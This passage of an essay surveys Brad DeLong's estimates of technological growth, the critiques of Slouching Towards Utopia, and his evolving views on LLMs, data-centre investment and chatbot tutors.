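The Industrial Revolution had started a century before 1870, so 1870 may be only a point on a curve that was already bending upwards. DeLong answered this objection in the Conversations with Tyler interview. By DeLong's account, technology improved by about half a percent a year between 1770 and 1870, but a third of that came from British and European coal that lay close to the surface, and another third from moving the world's manufacturing into the districts that did it best. By 1870 the cheap coal was nearly gone and the manufacturing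 had already moved. That left improvement of a sixth of a percent a year, enough to support population growth of a third of a percent with no rise in living standards. Without the laboratory and the corporation, DeLong thinks, the world would have settled into a "steampunk economy" of steam engines and widespread poverty. DeLong said he was about 70 percent sure of this. The division into thirds is a judgement, and DeLong offered no calculation for it in the interview.

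### Growth by era and the 80/20 arithmetic

DeLong's February 2026 post *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession* extends the estimates back to the Stone Age. He wrote it in reply to Yglesias, a columnist who no longer knew what to write about medium-term policy because of AI. The yearly rates in the last column follow from DeLong's figures.

| Period | Growth of technology, according to DeLong | Per year |
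|---|---|---|
| 48,000 to 8000 BCE | 1% per millennium | 0.001% |
| Bronze Age to 200 CE | 3% per century | 0.03% |
| 200 to 800 | Apparent decline | |
| 800 to 1600 | 10% per century | 0.1% |
| Commercial-Imperial Age | 25% per century | 0.2% |
| Industrial Revolution Age | 100% per century | 0.7% |
| Since 1875 | 2% per year | 2% |

DeLong calls such figures very rough, and they have changed over time. In 2022 DeLong told Cowen that technology grew by 5 percent a century before 1500 and by about 15 percent afterwards. The most important change is in the row for the Industrial Revolution. In the book, growth jumps from 0.45 to 2.1 percent around 1870, almost a fivefold increase. In the 2026 figures, it jumps from 0.7 to 2 percent, less than a threefold increase. The turning point is now less sharp, and DeLong dates it to 1875.

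At 2 percent a year, technology doubles in 35 years, or about a generation. In the same post DeLong explains that this growth is spread very unevenly. Over a generation, about 80 percent of the economy becomes a quarter more efficient, and the other 20 percent becomes five times as efficient or more. If the whole economy starts at 1, then:

0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 + 1 = 2

The large, slow part of the economy grows from 0.8 to 1, and the small, fast part from 0.2 to 1, so one fifth of the economy supplies four fifths of the growth and ends up as large as the rest. This sum values the new output at the old prices, but whatever people learn to make five times as efficiently usually gets much cheaper. If people kept spending 20 percent of their money on it, the standard calculation would be 1.25 to the power 0.8 times 5 to the power 0.2, and the economy would grow by only about 65 percent. The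 doubling therefore depends on people wanting much more of the things that become cheap, as they did with cloth and computing.

DeLong uses this arithmetic to make a political point. In each generation, one fifth of the economy is transformed and the people who worked in it lose their security, whereas a 2 percent improvement in everything each year would be comfortable. He counts five such upheavals, brought about by steam power, applied science, mass production, global supply chains and, at present, information and biotechnology. Governments have to rewrite the rules of society each time, and the next upheaval begins before they finish.

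DeLong took up the same long history in a lecture at All Souls College, Oxford, on 28 April 2026. The University of Oxford's *Sir John Hicks Memorial Lecture* lists him as that year's lecturer and gives the title as "Theories of Economic History". He has been publishing the text in parts, including one on agrarian "Societies-of-Domination" and another on the period after 1875 (DeLong 2026, *Zoom Video (& Slides) & Links to Edited Text*).

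### Hayek, Polanyi and a dispute with Tyler Cowen

DeLong writes in the book that people in 1870 would have expected a utopia if they had known how rich their descendants would be. To explain why it did not arrive, he contrasts two thinkers from Vienna. Friedrich Hayek saw that a market draws on what millions of people know and gives them a reason to act on it, so it produces solutions that no planner could find. Hayek also held that governments should not try to correct the results in the name of social justice, because doing so would wreck the system that produces the wealth.

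Karl Polanyi objected that people will not accept that, in a market, their wishes count only if they own something other people will pay for. They believe they also have rights to a stable community, steady work and the income they think they deserve. When the market takes these away, they turn to politics, and they may turn to Lenin or Mussolini as easily as to Keynes. DeLong distinguishes this from a demand for equality, since many people are angry that someone they consider less deserving receives the same treatment as they do.

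DeLong thinks humanity came closest to a solution after 1945, in the social democracies of the North Atlantic, which he describes in the book as a "shotgun marriage of Hayek and Polanyi blessed by Keynes". They kept markets and added social insurance and full employment. This arrangement broke down in the 1970s, and more market-oriented policies replaced it. DeLong had supported a milder form of those policies in Washington.

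Cowen thought the book treated Hayek unfairly. In the interview he pointed out that the Hayek of *The Constitution of Liberty* was not a laissez-faire thinker, since he favoured a welfare state, single-payer health insurance and vigorous antitrust law. DeLong replied that there were several Hayeks. One did accept universal health care, but another told fishermen with complaints about the market to "shut up and soldier", and a third hoped that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile would secure economic liberty. Cowen asked whether Hayek had been right about that, since Chile is a democracy today. DeLong sided with Margaret Thatcher, who had told Hayek that British constitutional traditions allowed other ways to reach the same goals.

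Neither persuaded the other, and Cowen ended the conversation by repeating that DeLong was too hard on Hayek. Cowen had the stronger case about what Hayek wrote, because DeLong conceded using Hayek as "a hook on which I can hang a set of ideas". This only slightly weakens the book's history, which requires only that influential people held those ideas, but it makes the book an unreliable guide to what Hayek believed.

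### Why the story stops in 2010, and what reviewers said

DeLong ends the long twentieth century in 2010 because by then it was clear that the rich countries would not recover properly from the recession of 2008. Growth did not return to its old pace, and voters were angry in several incompatible ways. Reviewers found this date harder to accept than his starting date of 1870. The blog Jabberwocking called it "a little less clear". Zach Carter judged the book "better at depicting the rise than explaining the fall" in a review that DeLong (2022) reposted as *Review of "Slouching Towards Utopia" for "Dissent"*.

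In Foreign Affairs (2022), Liaquat Ahamed admired the book but thought the ending premature. Growth since 1870 has come in waves, with fast periods from 1870 to 1913 and from 1945 to 1973. Each slow period before the present one gave way to a boom that few experts predicted. Ahamed noted that DeLong was gloomy about politics rather than a shortage of inventions. This made the gloom odder, because DeLong stresses throughout the book how much a few leaders' choices matter, and leaders could choose better next time. Ahamed also found a "gaping hole" in any history built around productivity, including DeLong's, because economists do not know what drives productivity. DeLong told Cowen that the review "really does send me over the moon", but did not answer its argument in that conversation.

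Robert Atkinson, who runs the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, was much harsher. His contribution to Atkinson, Carden and colleagues (2023), *In Review*, in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, accuses DeLong of rejecting both markets and growth. Atkinson says DeLong gives neither evidence nor logic for the claim that growth is over. He adds that authors in 1938 and 1978 could have written much the same book, and many did, just before growth picked up again.

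The first accusation is hard to reconcile with the text. DeLong writes in the introduction that economics in the twentieth century "has worked just shy of miracles", and that there is "every reason to believe prosperity will continue to grow" for centuries. According to DeLong, the old pace of growth and the political order that went with it ended in 2010. But even this weaker claim needs a reason to think the slowdown will last, and Atkinson and Ahamed have a strong case on this point. DeLong's later figures support their case, since the February 2026 post has technology growing at 2 percent a year since 1875, with no break in 2010.

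Emily Merchant, a scholar of science and technology studies, criticized the book's account of the boom. She called the knowledge index a "totally made-up metric" and objected that the book treats technology as something that simply appears and makes everyone better off. She argued that many of the inventions behind the boom gave some people power over others, and that household appliances did not free women from housework because custom decided who did it. She also doubted that $2 a day means the same thing in a society where people must buy everything as in one where they can live partly off common land. DeLong had himself called the index "my very crude personal guess". A more serious problem is that he calculates it from income and population, so it can show that growth sped up after 1870 but not that technology was the cause.

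In *Response to Comments on Slouching Towards Utopia* (2024), DeLong answered Merchant and three other critics and conceded a good deal. He agreed that technology in the book is a "deus ex machina" and that the book does not explain how people chose which technologies to develop, or who bore the burden. Twenty descriptions of inventions had been cut to two because the publisher was nervous about the length. In defence, DeLong cited his 89-year-old mother-in-law, who had left school at 16 to look after younger siblings and valued her washing machine above everything else she owned. This is a fair reply to the point about housework, but DeLong did not address the index or the meaning of $2 a day.

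DeLong conceded almost as much to Barry Eidlin, a sociologist who complained that DeLong's story had replaced the struggle between labour and capital with a contest between Hayek's ideas and Polanyi's. DeLong called this "sleight-of-hand" and "not excusable", but did not agree that the turn to the market in the 1970s was simply a victory for the rich. He cited Hobsbawm, who had written that even the British left came to see much of what Thatcher did as necessary. DeLong fully stood by the outline of his story, calling it the "least-false" one available for the years from 1870 to 2010.

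## How AI entered DeLong's writing

DeLong was writing about the economics of software more than twenty years before ChatGPT. In *Speculative Microeconomics for Tomorrow's Economy*, a draft of a chapter that MIT Press published in 2000, DeLong and Froomkin (1999) asked whether the usual case for markets would survive the internet. That case assumes that sellers can keep out people who don't pay, that serving two customers costs about twice as much as serving one, and that buyers can see what they are getting. Software fits none of these assumptions well, because anyone can copy it for almost nothing and it is hard to judge before use.

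Producers who can't charge their users may sell the users' attention to advertisers. DeLong and Michael Froomkin, a law professor, used network television to show how this goes wrong. Advertisers pay for the size of the audience, so a programme that 30 million people slightly prefer to watching nothing earns more than one that 500,000 people love. DeLong now has the same worry about AI. He and Froomkin also studied early shopping bots, which compared prices across online stores, but thought that software able to organise a person's life was "still far in the future".

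In DeLong and Summers (2001), *The 'New Economy'*, the question was how much computers would add to growth. Productivity growth, p, depends on how fast costs fall in the leading sector (pL) and in the rest of the economy (pR), and on the leading sector's share of spending, s:

p = s·pL + (1 − s)·pR

Suppose costs fall 20 percent a year in computing and 1 percent elsewhere. If computing takes 10 percent of spending, productivity grows 2.9 percent a year. If its share falls to 2 percent as it gets cheaper, growth drops to about 1.4 percent, and if its share rises to 20 percent, growth reaches 4.8 percent. Lighting's share of spending fell as it got cheaper. A middle-class urban American household uses over a hundred times as much artificial light as in 1800, but spends less than 1 percent of its income on it, down from about 4 percent. DeLong and Summers expected computing's share to rise because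 computers are a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across the economy and raises productivity in many industries.

They presented the paper in August 2001, after the crash of the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies. They argued that the crash revealed almost nothing about how far computers would change the economy. It showed only that a leading position in a high-tech market earns little unless something keeps competitors out. DeLong later returned to this distinction between a valuable technology and a profitable one.

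Before LLMs, DeLong's columns on AI were mostly about jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Problems* (DeLong, 2017) discussed a dispute between Summers and Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary. *The AI Debate We Need* (Mahroum, 2018) quotes DeLong's view that it is "profoundly unhelpful to stoke fears about robots". *Roboapocalypse* (DeLong, 2019) drew on the economist David Autor and on Michael Polanyi, Karl's brother, who observed that people know more than they can tell. A programmer can't write rules for a skill that nobody can put into words. This argument is a weaker defence of human jobs now than it was in 2019, because LLMs learn from examples and don't need the rules.

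### From ChatGPT to "MAMLM"

DeLong was posting about ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. ChatGPT is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In *Continuing to Worry at þe Chat-GPT4 Issue*, probably from spring 2023, DeLong described trying to build a chatbot, BradAssistantBot, that would answer as he would, using the text of *Slouching Towards Utopia*. When asked how the Soviet Union survived the first two years after the German invasion, the bot gave luck, resilience and help from allies as the reasons. DeLong had wanted an account of how Stalin lost one army after another and kept raising new ones. He could not see how a system that continues a page of text by looking for similar pages would ever get from the bot's answer to the one he wanted.

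DeLong estimated that a human brain was more than 30,000 times as complex as the model, and concluded that the model manipulated symbols without understanding them. But he also expected a "transformative technology" that might matter as much as the internet and improve much white-collar work tenfold. That December, DeLong questioned ChatGPT about the family relationships of French aristocrats and judged it "not even close" to a humanlike mind in *Are There Any Full Turing-Class Entities in the House* (DeLong, 2023).

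DeLong prefers the term "MAMLM", for Modern Advanced Machine-Learning Model, to "AI", and uses it in a recurring series called "Monday MAMLMs". In *Behind the Hype*, DeLong (2025) traces the objection to "AI" to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained of "wishful mnemonics", his term for names that describe what programmers hope their programs do. (DeLong's article incorrectly says that McDermott proposed the phrase as a name for the field.) "MAMLM" also avoids confusion over "GPT", which economists use for general-purpose technologies and computer scientists use for generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. DeLong likes to ask whether these transformers will turn out to be a general-purpose technology.

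In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, DeLong (2025) credited Emily Bender and her colleagues with the phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings together likely words without regard to their meaning. But he left the event frustrated that the panel had said so much about what AI isn't and so little about what it is. In his own account, MAMLMs let people question a database in ordinary language, and they also sort and predict from very large amounts of data by fitting extremely flexible mathematical functions.

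By then, his economic expectations had fallen well below the tenfold improvement of 2023. DeLong (2025), in *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, predicted a minimal effect on measured GDP in the short and medium run and compared LLMs to Excel. In a companion post published the same day, *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, he expected productivity gains to arrive as many small changes.

### The anthology super-intelligence

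In February 2026, DeLong replied to the columnist Yglesias, who saw two plausible futures for AI. It could level off as one more important invention, or it could improve itself into a superintelligence. DeLong argued that a superintelligence already exists and is made up of people. Since the invention of writing some 5,000 years ago, people have been able to use what others worked out in distant places and earlier centuries. DeLong calls this pooled knowledge, stored in writing and other information technology, the anthology super-intelligence. In his view, LLMs are a much better way to search and recombine it, and are "our tools, not our masters".

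DeLong wrote, "I am a Gopnikist," referring to Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who regards LLMs as a cultural technology, like print or the library, through which people learn from other people. On this view, asking whether an LLM is cleverer than a person is like asking the same about a library. A commenter on DeLong's newsletter, evidently Gopnik, added that cultural technologies have often used invented characters to pass on what people know. Zeus and Peter Rabbit, for example, are not real agents but teach social norms very effectively. This would help explain why people easily learn from a chatbot that talks like a person and mistake it for one.

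Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi hold a similar view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they call it a scandal that the 1990s idea of a "Singularity", in which machines suddenly outgrow human control, still shapes debate. Farrell compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complex society to a simple picture people can use. He made this case again in a November 2026 podcast interview, *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026).

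The weak point in DeLong's reply is that it mostly describes existing models, while Yglesias was asking about future ones. DeLong's own history of growth doesn't rule out the more dramatic future either. In that history, growth sped up when people found better ways to store, share and use knowledge, and DeLong thinks LLMs are one of those ways. His argument is stronger when he says that the problems of the next decade need attention whatever happens later, and that giving up on them helps nobody.

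In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This is hard to describe as better access to what people already knew, because nobody knew the proof. DeLong could answer that the proof recombines mathematics that people had written down, as human proofs do, and that a tool can outperform its user. He could then still call LLMs tools, but he would be conceding that they can outthink people in at least one demanding field.

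### Why build so many data centres?

By October 2025, DeLong was calling the AI boom a bubble, though a "Bubble-Plus", in *Yes: AI Is a Bubble*. A week later, DeLong (2025) wrote that many investors might lose their money but that the infrastructure and capabilities would last. He made the full argument on 5 December in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*.

DeLong's argument starts with the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres. Google, Facebook and Amazon earn enormous profits because people go to them first to search, socialise or shop. If people went first to another company's AI assistant instead, that company could take those profits. DeLong therefore expects all three to spend whatever it takes to offer their own assistants practically free. He thinks this leaves OpenAI or Anthropic little chance of becoming the next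 great platform. He compares them to Netscape, which hoped in the 1990s that its web browser would displace Windows, until Microsoft gave a browser away.

DeLong expects investors to sell, then panic, once they realise that few AI companies can charge much for what the hyperscalers provide free. The data centres, improved power grids and published code left behind, which he calls "compost", will still be available to laboratories and businesses that could never have paid for them.

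This mild outcome depends on who finances the boom. When shares collapse, shareholders lose their money, as in 2000. When borrowers default, the losses can bring down lenders too. DeLong's forecast was conditional on shareholders and venture capitalists providing the great bulk of the money, but in October he had listed debt among the boom's supports. By March 2026 he was warning that overbuilding could lead to another financial crisis like that of 2008.

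In the March post, *Rashomon-AI*, DeLong also admits to misjudging Uber. DeLong had thought the company would probably fail, because it was losing money on rides and investors would tire of paying for them. "I was wrong," DeLong wrote. Investors kept paying, and regulators kept looking away, long enough for Uber to establish itself in cities around the world. DeLong wondered whether he was underestimating investors' patience again, or whether it would be a mistake to learn too much from one company. A reader commented that DeLong had conceded too much, because Uber had lost $33 billion in its first 14 years and became profitable only after abandoning its original business model. If so, Uber shows that patient investors can give a company time to find a different business, which could also happen with AI companies.

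DeLong's account of the hyperscalers' motives is plausible but hard to test, since a company that expected large profits from AI would also build data centres. In *Rashomon-AI* he quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who points out that every hyperscaler reports more demand for computing than it can supply. Paying customers give the hyperscalers a reason to build other than defence, and DeLong had noted in December that several of these companies make a lot of money renting out computing. The boom was still going in late 2026, so his forecast of what a bust would leave behind remains untested.

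The same post describes LLMs as "modest workflow aids" for a technically minded minority, far less transformative than electrification. DeLong's main example is Chad Orzel, a physicist and blogger who is comfortable with code but had found little use for LLMs. When Orzel asked for help with a survey of about 150 rows, the first two attempts produced invented names and comments. DeLong reasons that if LLMs were already transforming expert work, people like Orzel would have reorganised their work around them. But one physicist is weak evidence, and a month earlier DeLong had written that the present economic upheaval was aimed directly at the learned professions.

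Given the Riemann proof, "modest" no longer describes what the best AI systems can do. It has held up better as a description of their effect on the whole economy, since Federal Reserve staff were still finding only small effects on productivity. The economist Charles Jones explains how both could be true in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future") (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article. He compares the economy to a chain whose strength depends on its weakest link. If a job consists of two tasks that take equal time, and AI does one of them instantly, output can only double. Jones, who joined Anthropic after finishing the article, expects such bottlenecks to delay faster growth for decades. But if AI eventually removes nearly all of them, he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent Americans are used to. DeLong's forecasts cover the period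 of delay but little of what might follow it.

### The Hedge Knight test

In February 2026, the economist John Quiggin wrote that his exchanges with OpenAI's Deep Research had begun to feel like working with a well-read junior co-author. DeLong replied with an experiment in *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks*. He asked ChatGPT (he does not give the version) to name the seven champions who fight for Ser Duncan the Tall in *The Hedge Knight*, a George R. R. Martin novella that HBO had just adapted. The question has one correct answer, which is easy to find online.

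DeLong counted nine failures in a row. ChatGPT's first answer was the best, with six names right and one man from the opposing side. When DeLong dictated a follow-up question, the software transcribed a comma as the word "Comma", and ChatGPT turned it into a knight called Ser Humfrey Cafferen, who is not in the story. Later lists confused two cousins and moved an enemy knight to Duncan's side. When asked for the opposing seven, ChatGPT got two right. Finally, DeLong supplied the correct list, and ChatGPT wrongly corrected it by replacing one cousin with the other.

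DeLong compared people who see understanding in an LLM to the admirers of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans was watching his questioners and using their posture as a cue to stop. DeLong objected to treating an LLM's fluency as evidence of what it understands or will soon be able to do, though he didn't object to treating it as a companion if that made it more useful.

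The test shows that ChatGPT could be confidently wrong about a simple fact and stay wrong after being told the answer, but it is weaker as a reply to Quiggin, who was writing about a different tool, one built for research. The nine failures are also not independent, because most came from a single conversation in which each answer could build on earlier mistakes. DeLong admitted that he hadn't done enough coding that winter to judge AI's usefulness for it, the area where others reported the most progress.

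### SubTuringBradBot

DeLong had meanwhile kept trying to build a chatbot version of himself. One early successor to BradAssistantBot, *Sub-Turing BradBot I*, offered "virtual office hours" on *Slouching Towards Utopia*. In *Standing Up a New Version of SubTuringBradBot*, DeLong (2025) released another version through ChatGPT and asked readers to send in anything insightful or weird it produced.

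The 2026 version instead uses a database of questions and answers that DeLong assembled from his writing. When a student asks a question, the software finds the most relevant entries and passes them to an LLM, which turns them into a reply. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces guesswork because the substance of the replies comes from DeLong's writing.

On 8 May, DeLong (2026) summed up a test of the bot as "So Close, & Yet so Far!" in *Standing Up SubTuringBradBot for First-Line Substantive Office Hours*. The bot sometimes described what the result of a command would have been instead of running it. DeLong had no idea how to explain the difference to a system that processes only text. But he also cautiously approved of the bot that month, in *Well! I Am Finally Optimistic About the SubTuringBradBot Project!*. The bot had given a good summary of his work with Eichengreen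 on the Marshall Plan and named four sources for it. DeLong now recommended the bot for students' first questions and planned to offer extra credit to those who used it and wrote about the experience.

In the same post, DeLong complains about waste. He had asked an LLM running on his own computer what was on the grocery list, a job that a one-line command does almost instantly. The machine ran at full power for three minutes, using about 7 watt-hours. By his rough estimate, this was 50,000 times the energy his brain needs to look at the refrigerator door. He sees the data-centre boom partly as an attempt to overcome this waste by spending money, because nobody yet knows how to make computers handle ordinary language efficiently.

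### Parrots that teach, and answers that are cheap to check

DeLong's view of what LLMs can do for a learner shifted in June 2026. He had been using one to work through a difficult sentence of Cicero, and a reader remarked that a parrot that teaches you Latin has done something the stochastic parrot metaphor was meant to rule out. In *Stochastic Parrots & Subturing Minds*, DeLong (2026) agreed that an LLM used in this way "does not act as a stochastic parrot", though it might still be one.

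He then compared prompting an LLM with reading. A printed page has no mind in it either, but a good reader imagines the author, asks them questions and works out the answers. People have always learned from writing this way, so an LLM can teach without understanding anything. DeLong had therefore changed his mind about the effects of LLMs but not about their nature. Much also depends on the user, since DeLong puts copying an LLM's words without understanding them at the bottom of his scale.

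DeLong is less sure about the teaching in the latest of these posts, *Exploring Truly Useful Use Cases for "AI"*, from 5 August. He gave an LLM the beginning of a sentence about Richard III and Henry Tudor's army and asked it to explain how it would choose the next word. The explanation of how such models work seemed clear and correct to him. But the output included a warning that every number in the explanation was made up, including a 55 percent probability for the word "defeated". DeLong could not tell whether he had learned something or only felt that he had.

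From this he drew a tentative rule that the real uses of LLMs are those where the output is "very cheap to check". A programmer can run a piece of code and see whether it works. An agent, an LLM that carries out a task in many steps, can try a thousand approaches and keep the one that succeeds. DeLong calls such agents "Clever Hanses at scale", and it doesn't matter that they understand nothing if a reliable test filters out their failures.

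DeLong's own list of uses includes summarising, even though the only sure way to check a summary is to read the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Being easy to check doesn't make an answer useful by itself, either. DeLong could check the list of knights in seconds, but he only learned that ChatGPT kept getting it wrong.

The Riemann proof fits the rule well because a proof can be very hard to find and still be far easier to verify, especially once someone has written it in a form that a computer can check line by line. The rule also explains Orzel's disappointment better than DeLong's earlier verdict of "modest workflow aids" does. Orzel's administrative work involved budgets and staffing, where the numbers have to be right and checking them takes nearly as long as producing them. If much office work is like that, AI could keep solving famous mathematical problems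 for some time before it saved a department chair even a few hours of work.
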